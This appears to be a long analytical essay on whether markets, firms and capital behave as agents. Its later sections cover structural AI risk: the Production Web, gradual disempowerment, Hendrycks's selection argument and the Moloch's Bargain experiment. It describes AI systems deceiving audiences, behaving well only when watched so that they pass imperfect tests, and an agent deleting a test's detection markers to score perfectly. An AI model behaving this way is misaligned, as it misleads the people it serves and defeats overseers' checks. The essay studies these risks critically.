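Tjalling Koopmans, another economist, objected to this use of selection. He thought that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximize profits, economists should model selection directly and check whether it leads to maximization. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the results of doing so.

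Koopmans's point affects predictions. If wages rise, firms that maximize profits will reconsider their staffing at once. Under selection alone, the average firm's staffing changes only as high-cost firms close or shrink, which might take years. If all firms use the same amount of labour, it doesn't change at all.

### Which firms and investors survive

Friedman's conclusion holds in a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. Prices are fixed, every firm has the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their profits. Those that maximize profits have the most to reinvest, so they eventually dominate the industry.

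Competition may not leave only profit maximizers if prices respond to what firms do. Nelson and Winter noticed that the most profitable way of running a firm may depend on market conditions, which change as some firms grow and others shrink. In 2002 Blume and Easley showed that only profit maximizers last if the economy reaches a steady state, but that it may never reach one, in which case inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Biologists would recognise this as frequency dependence, which also prevents natural selection from reliably raising mean fitness.

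Luck creates another difficulty, because the policy that is best for a firm's owners is not the one that gives the firm its best chance of survival. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms whose owners decide how much profit to take out and how much to leave in the business. Owners who want the most valuable stream of payments will leave in only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses will exhaust. Given enough time, selection therefore favours firms that keep more in reserve than is best for their owners.

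Selection among investors can be easier to analyse. Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Ben thinks the coin is fair. On each toss, they both stake all their wealth, splitting it between heads and tails according to the probabilities they believe. They then share the pot in proportion to how much each staked on the winning side. Heads multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, and tails multiplies it by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Ann has about 7.5 times as much as Ben. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, she has more than 500 million times as much.

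Their shares of the total wealth follow the same rule as the shares of types in a population, with an investor's "fitness" being the probability they gave to what happened. The share of the money on heads rises from 55% to practically 60%, so an observer could say that the market has learned the true odds. But this happens only because Ann knew them already. Selection favours the investor who is least wrong, so if Ann had believed that heads came up 75% of the time, Ben would have ended up with nearly everything, and the market's odds would have settled at 50%, which is also wrong.

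Saving matters as well as forecasting. Suppose Ann is right about the coin but spends 5% of her wealth before each toss, while Ben spends 2%. After 1,000 tosses, Ben's extra saving has more than made up for his worse forecasts, and Ann has less than one fifty-thousandth as much as he does.

Blume and Easley give general conditions under which only investors with correct beliefs survive, however cautious or bold they are. Investors must be equally patient, at least one must have correct beliefs, and the economy's total resources must stay within limits. Markets must also be complete, which means that people can trade on every possible event.

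If markets are incomplete, accurate forecasters can disappear. Optimists may push the price of an asset so high that the best choice for people with accurate beliefs is to save less and consume more now. Their share of wealth then dwindles, and the optimists end up owning the market. An observer who assumed that accurate forecasters always prosper in markets would then trust the prices too much.

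### Traders who bid at random

Even without selection, a market can look purposeful. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that bid at random. The programs' strategy took up a single line of code.

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes one of these markets, with six buyers and six sellers. Each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell, and each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers offered a random price between zero and their value. The traders had no memory, learned nothing and never tried to get a better deal. Prices still tended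 towards $82 to $86, the range where supply and demand crossed.

The usual measure of such a market is its efficiency, meaning the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible. Gode and Sunder compared these constrained random traders with human traders and with random traders that could also make deals at a loss. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in per cent, for five markets with different patterns of supply and demand:

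| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

Sunder recalls that he and Gode were so surprised that they spent months looking for bugs in the software. They found many, but none that changed the result.

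Traders' refusal to accept losses is only part of the explanation. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) uses an example in which five units are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to buyers, and five units cost sellers 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total gain is 15, which comes from matching the three highest values with the three lowest costs. If 10 is instead matched with 9, 8 with 7, and so on, there are five trades that each gain 1. Nobody loses, but the total gain is only 5, an efficiency of 33%.

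The auction makes such bad matches less likely. At any moment, only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count. A buyer who values a unit at 10 makes higher random bids on average than one who values it at 4, and so usually trades sooner. After the buyers who value the good most and the cheapest sellers have traded, those left can agree only on a narrower range of prices, so later trades happen closer to the price where supply meets demand.

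Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. They regarded the ban on losses as part of that structure, like a rule that nobody may spend more than they have. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no real market has such a rule. To enforce it, the organisers would have to find out what every buyer thought the goods were worth and take away any extra money. The ban therefore describes how the traders behave, and it accounts for the large difference between the two kinds of random trader. This objection seems right. The experiment shows that traders don't need to look for the best deal as long as they refuse deals that lose them money.

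Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the prices converge. In their simulations of the random traders, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had settled if one contract sold for $624, the next for $371 and a third for $736, and the same thing happened every day. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten had already found that even the average price comes close to the predicted one only when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep.

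Efficiency still depends on the market's rules. In the original design, a random trader can keep making new offers until one succeeds. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, if traders can't do this, avoiding losses no longer guarantees an efficient result, and learning helps a great deal.

A market can come close to an efficient result without any trader aiming at it and without selection, since none of the random traders goes bankrupt or copies another. Adding selection can make the result worse. In 1990 researchers held a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute for 30 trading programs. The winner, by Todd Kaplan, waited while others negotiated and stepped in when a bid and an asking price were close. The organisers then let profitable programs become more numerous. Kaplan's program spread at first, but once it was in the majority the market became less efficient, and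 the mix of programs fluctuated.

The success of later trading programs also depends on their competition. One program, AA, was considered the best published trading strategy until *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) reported results from more than a million simulated market sessions. Whether AA won depended on which other programs were present and in what proportions, so "selection favours the best trader" has no fixed meaning in such a market.

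### When a group is less consistent than its members

Even if everyone in a market chooses consistently, the market as a whole may not. Suppose a baker owns 12 loaves of bread and a winemaker owns 12 bottles of wine. The baker always wants two bottles and spends the rest of her income on bread. The winemaker always wants two loaves and spends the rest of his on wine. At any given prices, each can sell what they own and buy what they want:

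| | Bread $1, wine $2 | Bread $2, wine $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | 8 loaves, 2 bottles | 11 loaves, 2 bottles |
| Winemaker | 2 loaves, 11 bottles | 2 loaves, 8 bottles |
| Together | 10 loaves, 13 bottles | 13 loaves, 10 bottles |

Their combined income is $36 in both cases. When bread is cheap, they choose 10 loaves and 13 bottles, although 13 loaves and 10 bottles would have cost only $33. When bread is expensive, they choose 13 loaves and 10 bottles, although the other combination would have cost $33. A single shopper with steady tastes would never do this, because the first choice implies a preference for 10 loaves and 13 bottles, and the second implies the opposite preference.

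When bread becomes more expensive, the baker gets richer and the winemaker gets poorer, and the baker spends most of her extra money on bread. Neither person's tastes have changed, but someone who treated the pair as one agent would have to conclude that its preferences between bread and wine had changed.

The two people's market may also fail to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. If a loaf and a bottle each cost $1, the two people want exactly the 12 loaves and 12 bottles that exist, so the market is in equilibrium. If bread becomes slightly cheaper, they want fewer than 12 loaves. Some bread goes unsold, its sellers cut the price again, and the market moves further from equilibrium. The price of wheat may rise when a port closes and then fall back, but we can't assume every market behaves that way.

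The general result is the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, named after three economists who proved versions of it in the 1970s. It concerns excess demand, which is the amount people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. Even if everyone has the tastes that textbooks assume, total excess demand need have only three regular properties. It changes with prices without sudden jumps, the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing. Almost any pattern with these properties could arise in some economy of textbook consumers, as long as no price gets too close to zero, including patterns with many equilibria or no stable equilibrium.

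The problem affects models that treat all the consumers in an economy as one "representative agent". Kirman (1992) writes in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this agent "deserves a decent burial". Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that the problem can occur even if everyone has the same tastes and nearly the same income. Michael Jerison constructed a case in which the representative agent makes the same choices as the group but prefers one situation to another when every member prefers the reverse. A government that chose the situation this agent prefers would make everyone worse off.

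Policies can also change who the representative agent is. Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe studied a rule that limits how much investors may borrow to buy shares. The rule constrains only some investors, so the imaginary agent that matched the market before the rule no longer matches it afterwards, and a forecast based on that agent's preferences would be wrong.

The group does choose like one person if everyone, rich or poor, divides their money among goods in the same proportions. The baker and the winemaker don't meet this condition. In *A snippet on representative agents* (2009), the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q, offers a more practical defence of treating a group as one person. Suppose oranges cost twice as much as apples. Whatever their tastes, people who trade both will buy each fruit until they would just be willing to swap two apples for one more orange. Quiggin therefore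 doubts that adding differences in taste to standard economic models would change their forecasts much. A reader replied that it still matters who receives the extra oranges if the supply increases, since some people may not want apples at all.

Kirman agrees that groups are sometimes orderly, but he thinks diversity may be the reason. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if tastes are spread out widely enough, total demand becomes well behaved even if consumers don't maximize anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. As in Gode and Sunder's result, the group may look rational, but studying how its members choose would not reveal why. The theorem removes the argument that markets must behave like agents because their members do, though it doesn't prove that markets never behave that way.

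### How strongly selection acts on firms

Alchian's argument depends on firms failing or copying one another often enough to change an industry. Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that selection among corporations is too weak to produce anything complicated. Companies compete, fail and occasionally create new companies, but the new ones don't closely resemble their parents. Much of a company's character comes from the people at the top, whom a new company can't copy. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection has only about four generations to accumulate its effects. DNA copies itself with roughly one error in a hundred million letters, so useful genes can build on one another for millions of generations.

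Yudkowsky compares bankruptcies to exploding stars. Stars that explode early are less likely to be there when we look, but this doesn't make new stars last longer, because nothing copies the features of the survivors. Similarly, bankruptcy removes some incompetent companies, but people designed nearly everything complicated about the ones that survive.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds that some companies remain much more efficient than others for long periods. If the best could copy themselves, their copies would have taken over whole industries. Bankruptcy also gives little information about what went wrong, because a company makes millions of decisions and its failure doesn't show whether the cause was the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a war abroad.

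Evolutionary economists answer that firms need not have offspring. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter treat a firm's routines, or regular ways of doing things, as something like its genes. A routine for setting prices or checking quality can outlast the people who began it, and it spreads when the firm expands or other firms copy it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader made a similar point, and another replied that most American manufacturers were slow to adopt statistical quality control, which its supporters had promoted since the 1930s. This is only one case, but it suggests that even useful routines don't always spread quickly.

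The disagreement is partly about what selection is meant to explain. Building a complicated organisation by selection would require accurate copying over many generations, and Yudkowsky is right that firms don't have this. Making an existing type of firm more common requires much less. A third reader pointed out that a single round of selection can have dramatic effects if the right variant is already present. If a tenth of the lenders in a town have lax standards, and a boom lets them grow while half the others close, the industry will change a good deal even though no lender has produced new lenders.

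Imitation can also change an industry faster than bankruptcy can, since a manager can adopt a rival's pricing rule in a week. But the manager chooses what to copy and may foresee the results. The more an industry changes through imitation, the more its direction depends on what managers understand and want, and the less we learn from comparing it with bacteria.

### Why a firm may be an agent when its market isn't

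*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a competitive market as "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". The market compares the offers that people make, but somebody has to think of the offers. Firms work differently from markets. In most companies, a manager or a computer program decides which janitor cleans which floor, rather than an auction among the janitors.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for calling a group an agent. The group must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants things to be, and the ability to act on the two together. It must also be reasonably consistent, which they show is harder to achieve than it seems.

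Suppose a board of three directors will open a new shop only if there is enough demand and the rent is affordable. The first director thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks the rent is too high, and the third thinks there is too little demand. Each director thinks any condition they don't dispute is met. The board therefore believes by two votes to one that there is enough demand, and by the same margin that the rent is affordable. But it also votes two to one against opening the shop.

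A board can deal with this by voting only on the two conditions and then doing what follows from them, or by noticing the conflict and discussing the matter again. Such procedures give the company a position of its own, which may differ from what most of the directors think about the shop. The company can write this position down, base staff instructions on it and change it when the facts change.

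The baker and the winemaker have no such procedure. Nobody compares the pair's total purchases at one set of prices with those at another, and nothing would happen if somebody did. Prices carry information about what people want and what things cost, so a market might satisfy the first of List and Pettit's conditions in a loose sense, but it is hard to see what would satisfy the second. Sellers want high prices and buyers want low ones, and the market has no further state that determines which result to pursue.

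Not every firm is an agent by this standard. A company whose departments ignore the board may be closer to a small market, because it lacks the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an organism. Some markets, in turn, serve the goals of whoever runs them. If a company owns an online marketplace and adjusts its fees and search results to increase sales, the marketplace serves the company's goal rather than one of its own. Likewise, a market in which a cartel meets to set output serves the cartel's goal. It therefore helps to check whether somebody runs a market before attributing a goal to the market itself.

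### Nick Land's claim about capital

The British philosopher Nick Land, a major influence on accelerationism, claims that capital is literally an intelligence that pursues its own growth. "Machinic Desire" (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. "Teleoplexy" (2014) is more sober but still treats capitalism as a process that makes itself more intelligent.

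Land's case is stronger than its science-fiction language suggests. Prices combine information that no single person has, so a market does something like thinking. Profits pay for better machines and methods, which bring more profits. People first built up capital in order to consume more, but those who consume too much lose ground to those who reinvest. Over time, growth becomes the end and human wants a means to it. The fact that no one in the system intends this doesn't refute the argument, since no single cell in a brain intends anything either.

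Some of the economics supports Land's view, and it is probably the best evidence for that view. It doesn't depend on any analogy with brains. Ben was wrong about the coin, yet he ended up with nearly all the wealth because he spent less. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms survive longer if they keep more money than is best for their owners. In both cases, selection favours keeping capital invested over using it for what people want.

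But selection favours a larger *share* of capital, not a larger total. Kaplan's trading program became more common by taking deals that others had negotiated, and the traders' total gains fell as a result. If lenders compete by taking risks that eventually ruin most of them, the boldest may increase their share every year until the crash. An intelligence that wanted total capital to grow would restrain these lenders, but competition alone doesn't, for the same reason that it doesn't stop defectors from spreading in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

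Growth that feeds on itself isn't enough to show a goal either. A forest fire dries out nearby trees, which helps it spread, but it doesn't go round a lake to reach more trees. Capital does seem to get round obstacles. If one country raises taxes, for example, money may move to another. The decisions of investors, who have goals, information and other countries to choose from, explain this movement. To show that capital has a goal of its own, Land would need cases where it gets round an obstacle and neither the investors' aims nor selection among investors explains how.

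He could answer that brains work this way too, since in principle we can explain everything a person does by what their neurons do. But treating a person as an agent lets us predict things we could not work out from the neurons. With capital, we can usually make better predictions from who owns it, what they expect and which rules they face than by asking what capital wants. The price system's resemblance to thinking doesn't change this. Gode and Sunder's random traders also produced an efficient result that none of them could have calculated, but their market had no plan for the next day and would have done nothing to prevent its own closure.

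Land's claim could become true of something narrower, such as a single company that came to control most investment, used software to compare its options, and always chose the one that would make its holdings grow fastest. That company would satisfy List and Pettit's conditions, and its goal would be the growth of capital. People who wanted to stop it would know where to start, because it would have an address, a budget and a procedure for making decisions.

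## What optimizer language gets right and wrong about structural AI risk

Few people who worry about competition in AI go as far as Nick Land. Most claim only that competition will push the technology in a harmful direction whoever takes part, which could be true even if competition has no goal. If one company refuses to replace its staff with AI, its customers may leave for a cheaper rival, and the industry ends up just as automated. Someone who says that the market "wants" automation is at least right that persuading one company to stop automating, or replacing its chief executive, may not change the result.

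### When it doesn't matter who acts

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing the destination. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, says in a comment posted as tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome of such a process better than particular firms do.

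Critch's main illustration is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies that use software to automate management pull ahead of those that don't. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, retire their human staff on generous terms and sell people cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch retells the story with engineering automated before management, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and both versions end the same way.

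The mechanism is competitive pressure to produce, which combines an incentive with selection. Managers automate because they see rivals pulling ahead, and companies that don't automate fall behind, though nobody plans the outcome. Critch describes the pressure as a control loop that keeps the world "on track" but advises against treating such processes as agents.

The restaurant example makes the process in the Production Web story look more purposeful than it is. The walkers all want dinner, so the straggler returns because of their own goal. Nobody in the Production Web wants the oxygen to run out. That process continues because a rival takes the business of any company that drops out. This protects the outcome against the loss of one company, but not against a rule that binds them all. If a regulator required every company to keep a human manager and enforced the rule, no company could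 win customers by doing without one, so competition alone would not counteract the rule.

The story also includes a more ordinary failure. The companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training shaped during the early boom. Owners would presumably tell faithful AI managers to protect the oxygen, so the story needs a reason why this doesn't happen. The failure would be structural if, for example, each board stopped reviewing its AI manager's decisions because reviews take time and its rivals had given them up. But if an AI manager pursued production against its owners' clear instructions, better training of that one system could have prevented the harm.

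### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that needs no conspiracy among AI systems. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. People influence these systems openly, by voting or boycotting, but also by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. The paper's closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent.

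Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". That is a claim about selection. Most of the other mechanisms they describe are incentives or deliberate strategies, and each calls for a different response:

| What happens | Kind of mechanism | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't | Selection, and an incentive for managers who see it coming | A rule that binds every company |
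| Firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over | Incentive, based on a forecast | Subsidies for training, or a different forecast |
| A chatbot personality spreads because AI models easily reproduce it | Selection among cultural variants | Developers train it out of their models |
| Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to heed citizens | Incentive | Legal protections that people secure while governments still need them |
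| AI companies campaign against regulation | Deliberate strategy | Disclosure rules and rival campaigns |

"Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile chatbot personality, emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Nobody intended this, and it is probably the clearest case of blind selection in the paper. It did little harm, and developers now usually modify their models to prevent it.

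Kulveit and colleagues expect the mechanisms to reinforce one another, so that a remedy for one may worsen another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could support people by taxing AI companies and distributing the money. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. This is a good reason not to assume that states will always correct markets, though it doesn't show that they can't. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them.

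The scenario also assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share this assumption, sometimes without stating it. Competition may give companies a reason to seek that progress, but it can't guarantee it.

### Whether competition destroys everything people value

Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch goes further than either of these scenarios, predicting that competition will eventually destroy every human value. As Zvi explains the reasoning, whatever people value uses some resources, and a competitor that cares only about winning will take those resources if it can. The better it becomes at winning, the less it will leave for anything else.

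Zvi replies that the world doesn't look like this. Most communities get most people to contribute, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy. In his view, people who despair are picturing something close to perfect competition, with many sellers, identical products, free entry and complete information. Few real markets are like that. He also suspects that people often give up what they value to be seen giving it up, rather than because the sacrifice makes them more competitive, though he admits he hasn't yet justified this.

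A reply on the blog Nintil challenges the examples themselves. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, people obey a rule they hate because they fear one another. The reply adds families to this country. Someone tells their relatives over dinner that the rule is senseless, and relatives don't usually kill each other. They stop enforcing the rule among themselves and talk to friends, and the system gradually collapses. This may be too hopeful, since a real dictatorship would have informers, but it shows that the trap depends on people being unable to talk safely.

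Another of Alexander's examples has 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. If all of them pollute, nobody makes a profit. If they all install filters that cost $300 a month, each farm earns $700. But a farm that disconnects its filter earns $999, because it saves $300 and loses only $1 from its own pollution. The others earn $699, and they soon disconnect their filters too.

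Nintil argues that people usually face such choices repeatedly, with partners they know, and that they care at least a little about others. Markets therefore contain the values of the people in them, not only the pursuit of profit. Nintil concedes to Alexander that much of education is a wasteful contest for credentials, and that politicians keep prison sentences too long for fear of looking soft on crime.

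*Gradual Disempowerment* has the best answer to both bloggers. AI might replace the customers who refuse bad products, the workers who refuse bad jobs and the officials who refuse bad orders. If markets are decent because they consist of people, past markets are weaker evidence about markets run by machines. Zvi himself says that everyday resistance won't be enough against an artificial general intelligence or another very strong optimizer.

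This answer shows that familiar restraints could disappear, but not that every value would. A lot depends on how much a value slows growth. Suppose two automated companies reinvest their profits. One grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 9.9% because it spends a hundredth of its profits on food and housing for people. If they start out equal, the first will take about 760 years to become twice as large as the second. But if the second company has people check all its decisions, and this cuts its growth to 5%, the first will be twice as large in 15 years. So competition threatens human supervision much sooner than it threatens small amounts of generosity. A stronger company might also seize what the other owns, but that would depend on law and military power, not on a difference in growth rates.

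### Who sees a new rule coming

People who describe competition as an adversary often expect it to anticipate and prevent regulation. Some evidence supports this. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising, and note that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some rules to protect future profits.

Suppose a government proposes three months of safety tests for every new AI model. The companies estimate what the tests would cost them and hire lobbyists before the law takes effect. This response comes from the companies' own foresight rather than from selection among them, because no company has lost a customer to the rule yet. Past selection may have left more companies that keep lobbyists, but somebody still has to read each new proposal and decide whether to fight it.

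Attributing the foresight to the companies also leads to better predictions. A company that already tests its models for three months might support the rule because it would slow down its rivals. Someone who expected "the market" to resist would miss this. A government can also negotiate with a company, offer it a longer transition or make it disclose its lobbying, none of which would work on resistant bacteria.

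Competition also does not always push in one direction. Critch's third version of the Production Web assumes that countries with strict rules must loosen them or fall behind. Nintil cites research that found no such race to the bottom in pollution or environmental certification, but some evidence of one in labour regulation. Critch also notes that policy researchers have found races to the top and to the middle.

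Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that passengers care about crashes, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, the airline had to pay large settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to lower its standards.

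These cases show that competition can reward safety if customers notice danger or regulators punish it. AI may not meet those conditions as easily. A plane crash is hard to hide and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system that spreads false news may please its users and harm other people. Boudry and Friederich add that regulators can list the main ways a reactor fails, while general-purpose AI can cause harm in far more ways, and its developers understand its inner workings less well than engineers understand a reactor's.

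### Wild animals or domestic ones

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes an influential argument that competition will produce dangerous AI through natural selection. He argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. He adds that natural selection usually favours selfishness. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread. He expects selection to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power, and thinks this could happen fast because many generations of AI might pass in minutes.

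His most concrete example involves the limits companies set for their AI agents. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first must refuse to do. If the second company grows and others copy it, agents with weak limits become more common.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a broad sense, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. So a useful and obedient program could be selfish because many companies buy it. The conclusion that AI systems will deceive us and take power requires a stronger kind of selfishness, which the three conditions alone don't establish.

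Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection about "natural selection". Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but it has produced many gentle and obedient breeds because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks thinks the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but they think it determines which traits spread. In the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, selfishness spreads because it helps animals reproduce. So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop, copy and release.

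Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, meaning human control over reproduction. A domesticated system may still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the most lethal AI weapons. Breeders also don't have to understand what they are breeding. Farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. Boudry and Friederich think the real danger would come if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. They agree with Hendrycks that selfish and domineering systems would probably evolve in that case.

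Hendrycks has a good reply to part of this. Breeders select what they want, and companies may want agents that bend the law. His example of the two companies requires only customers who reward profit and don't ask how the agent earned it, not blind selection. Boudry and Friederich can answer that courts and regulators also affect which agents companies choose. The disagreement then depends on what buyers reward and what they can detect, which differs by industry.

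Detection is a weak point in the comparison with dogs. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might understand how people select it and hide its motives. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection wouldn't explain its selfishness. They say a Darwinian explanation would require deceit to build up over many generations without developers effectively countering it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

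Imperfect tests could favour concealment even if every developer is trying to remove faults. Suppose 100 faulty models include 50 that misbehave openly and 50 that misbehave only when nobody is watching. If a test catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, 50 faulty models remain, and 45 of them hide their misbehaviour. If developers base the next generation on the models that passed, concealment may become more common among the remaining faults.

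Boudry and Friederich illustrate human control by noting that GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and produce GPT-5. AI now does more of the work of developing new versions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes two systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², whose agents change their own code, test the results and keep the successful versions. These agents aren't feral, because people set up the experiments and choose the tests. But the tests determine which versions are kept, so a mistake in a test affects every later version.

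### A fast search with the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's paper, from November 2026, contains a model in which such a search and natural selection pull in different directions. We can picture it with animals that nest on high or low ground. In wet years only those on high ground have offspring, and in dry years only those on low ground do. If the chance of a wet year is $p$, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share $p$ of its members nest on high ground. If a share $f$ do so instead, the lineage loses this much growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale:

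$$\text{loss} = p\,(\ln p - \ln f) + (1-p)\,\bigl(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-f)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when $f$ equals $p$ and increases as they move apart.

Suppose the climate changes so that 60% of years are wet instead of 40%. One animal in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already follows a 60% rule. All the others still follow a 40% rule, but in each generation they try a variant of their rule, an evaluator judges it, and they move towards the evaluator's target. If the target is correct, they adapt much faster than they would by natural selection alone.

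If the evaluator's target is mistakenly set at 70%, the animals approach it just as fast, and the evaluator records steady progress. Lo and Zhao prove that trying more variants gets the animals to the wrong target sooner and does nothing to correct it. Meanwhile, natural selection slowly favours the small lineage that kept the 60% rule, because that lineage leaves more descendants. With the settings from Lo and Zhao's main example, the improving animals get within about half a percentage point of 70% in ten generations, while the small lineage needs roughly 400 generations to become half the population. If the evaluator's target is 65%, the lineage needs about 1,700, because a smaller mistake reduces the number of descendants by less, so selection against it is weaker.

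Hendrycks argues that selection is the danger and human intentions are the protection, whereas in this model an explicit target causes the harm and selection eventually repairs it. The repair happens only because the model assumes that the right behaviour also leaves the most descendants. If deceptive products sell best, selection among companies will not restore honesty. Selection also cannot spread a better rule that nobody has kept, which may be the situation if every company uses the same faulty test.

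Lo and Zhao give a real example of a faulty test. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had to reduce false claims about which tools it had used. It got a perfect score by deleting the markers the test used to detect those claims.

### Training models to please an audience

People often take "Moloch's Bargain", an experiment by Batu El and James Zou, as evidence of what competition does to AI. El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they used 1,024 real examples for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two versions of each message, and a third model played 20 simulated people who gave their opinions and chose the version they preferred.

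El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One method kept the version that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to produce more like it. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They then set the trained models against the originals and had another AI model check the messages for deception. These are the results for text feedback:

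| Task and model | Win rate above 50%, in percentage points | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"Deceptive" means that a pitch misrepresented the product in the sales task, and it means disinformation in the other two. One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

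The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14.0% rise in deception. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled.

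The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, and the models again learned to win. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and populist rhetoric in elections by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The sales gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

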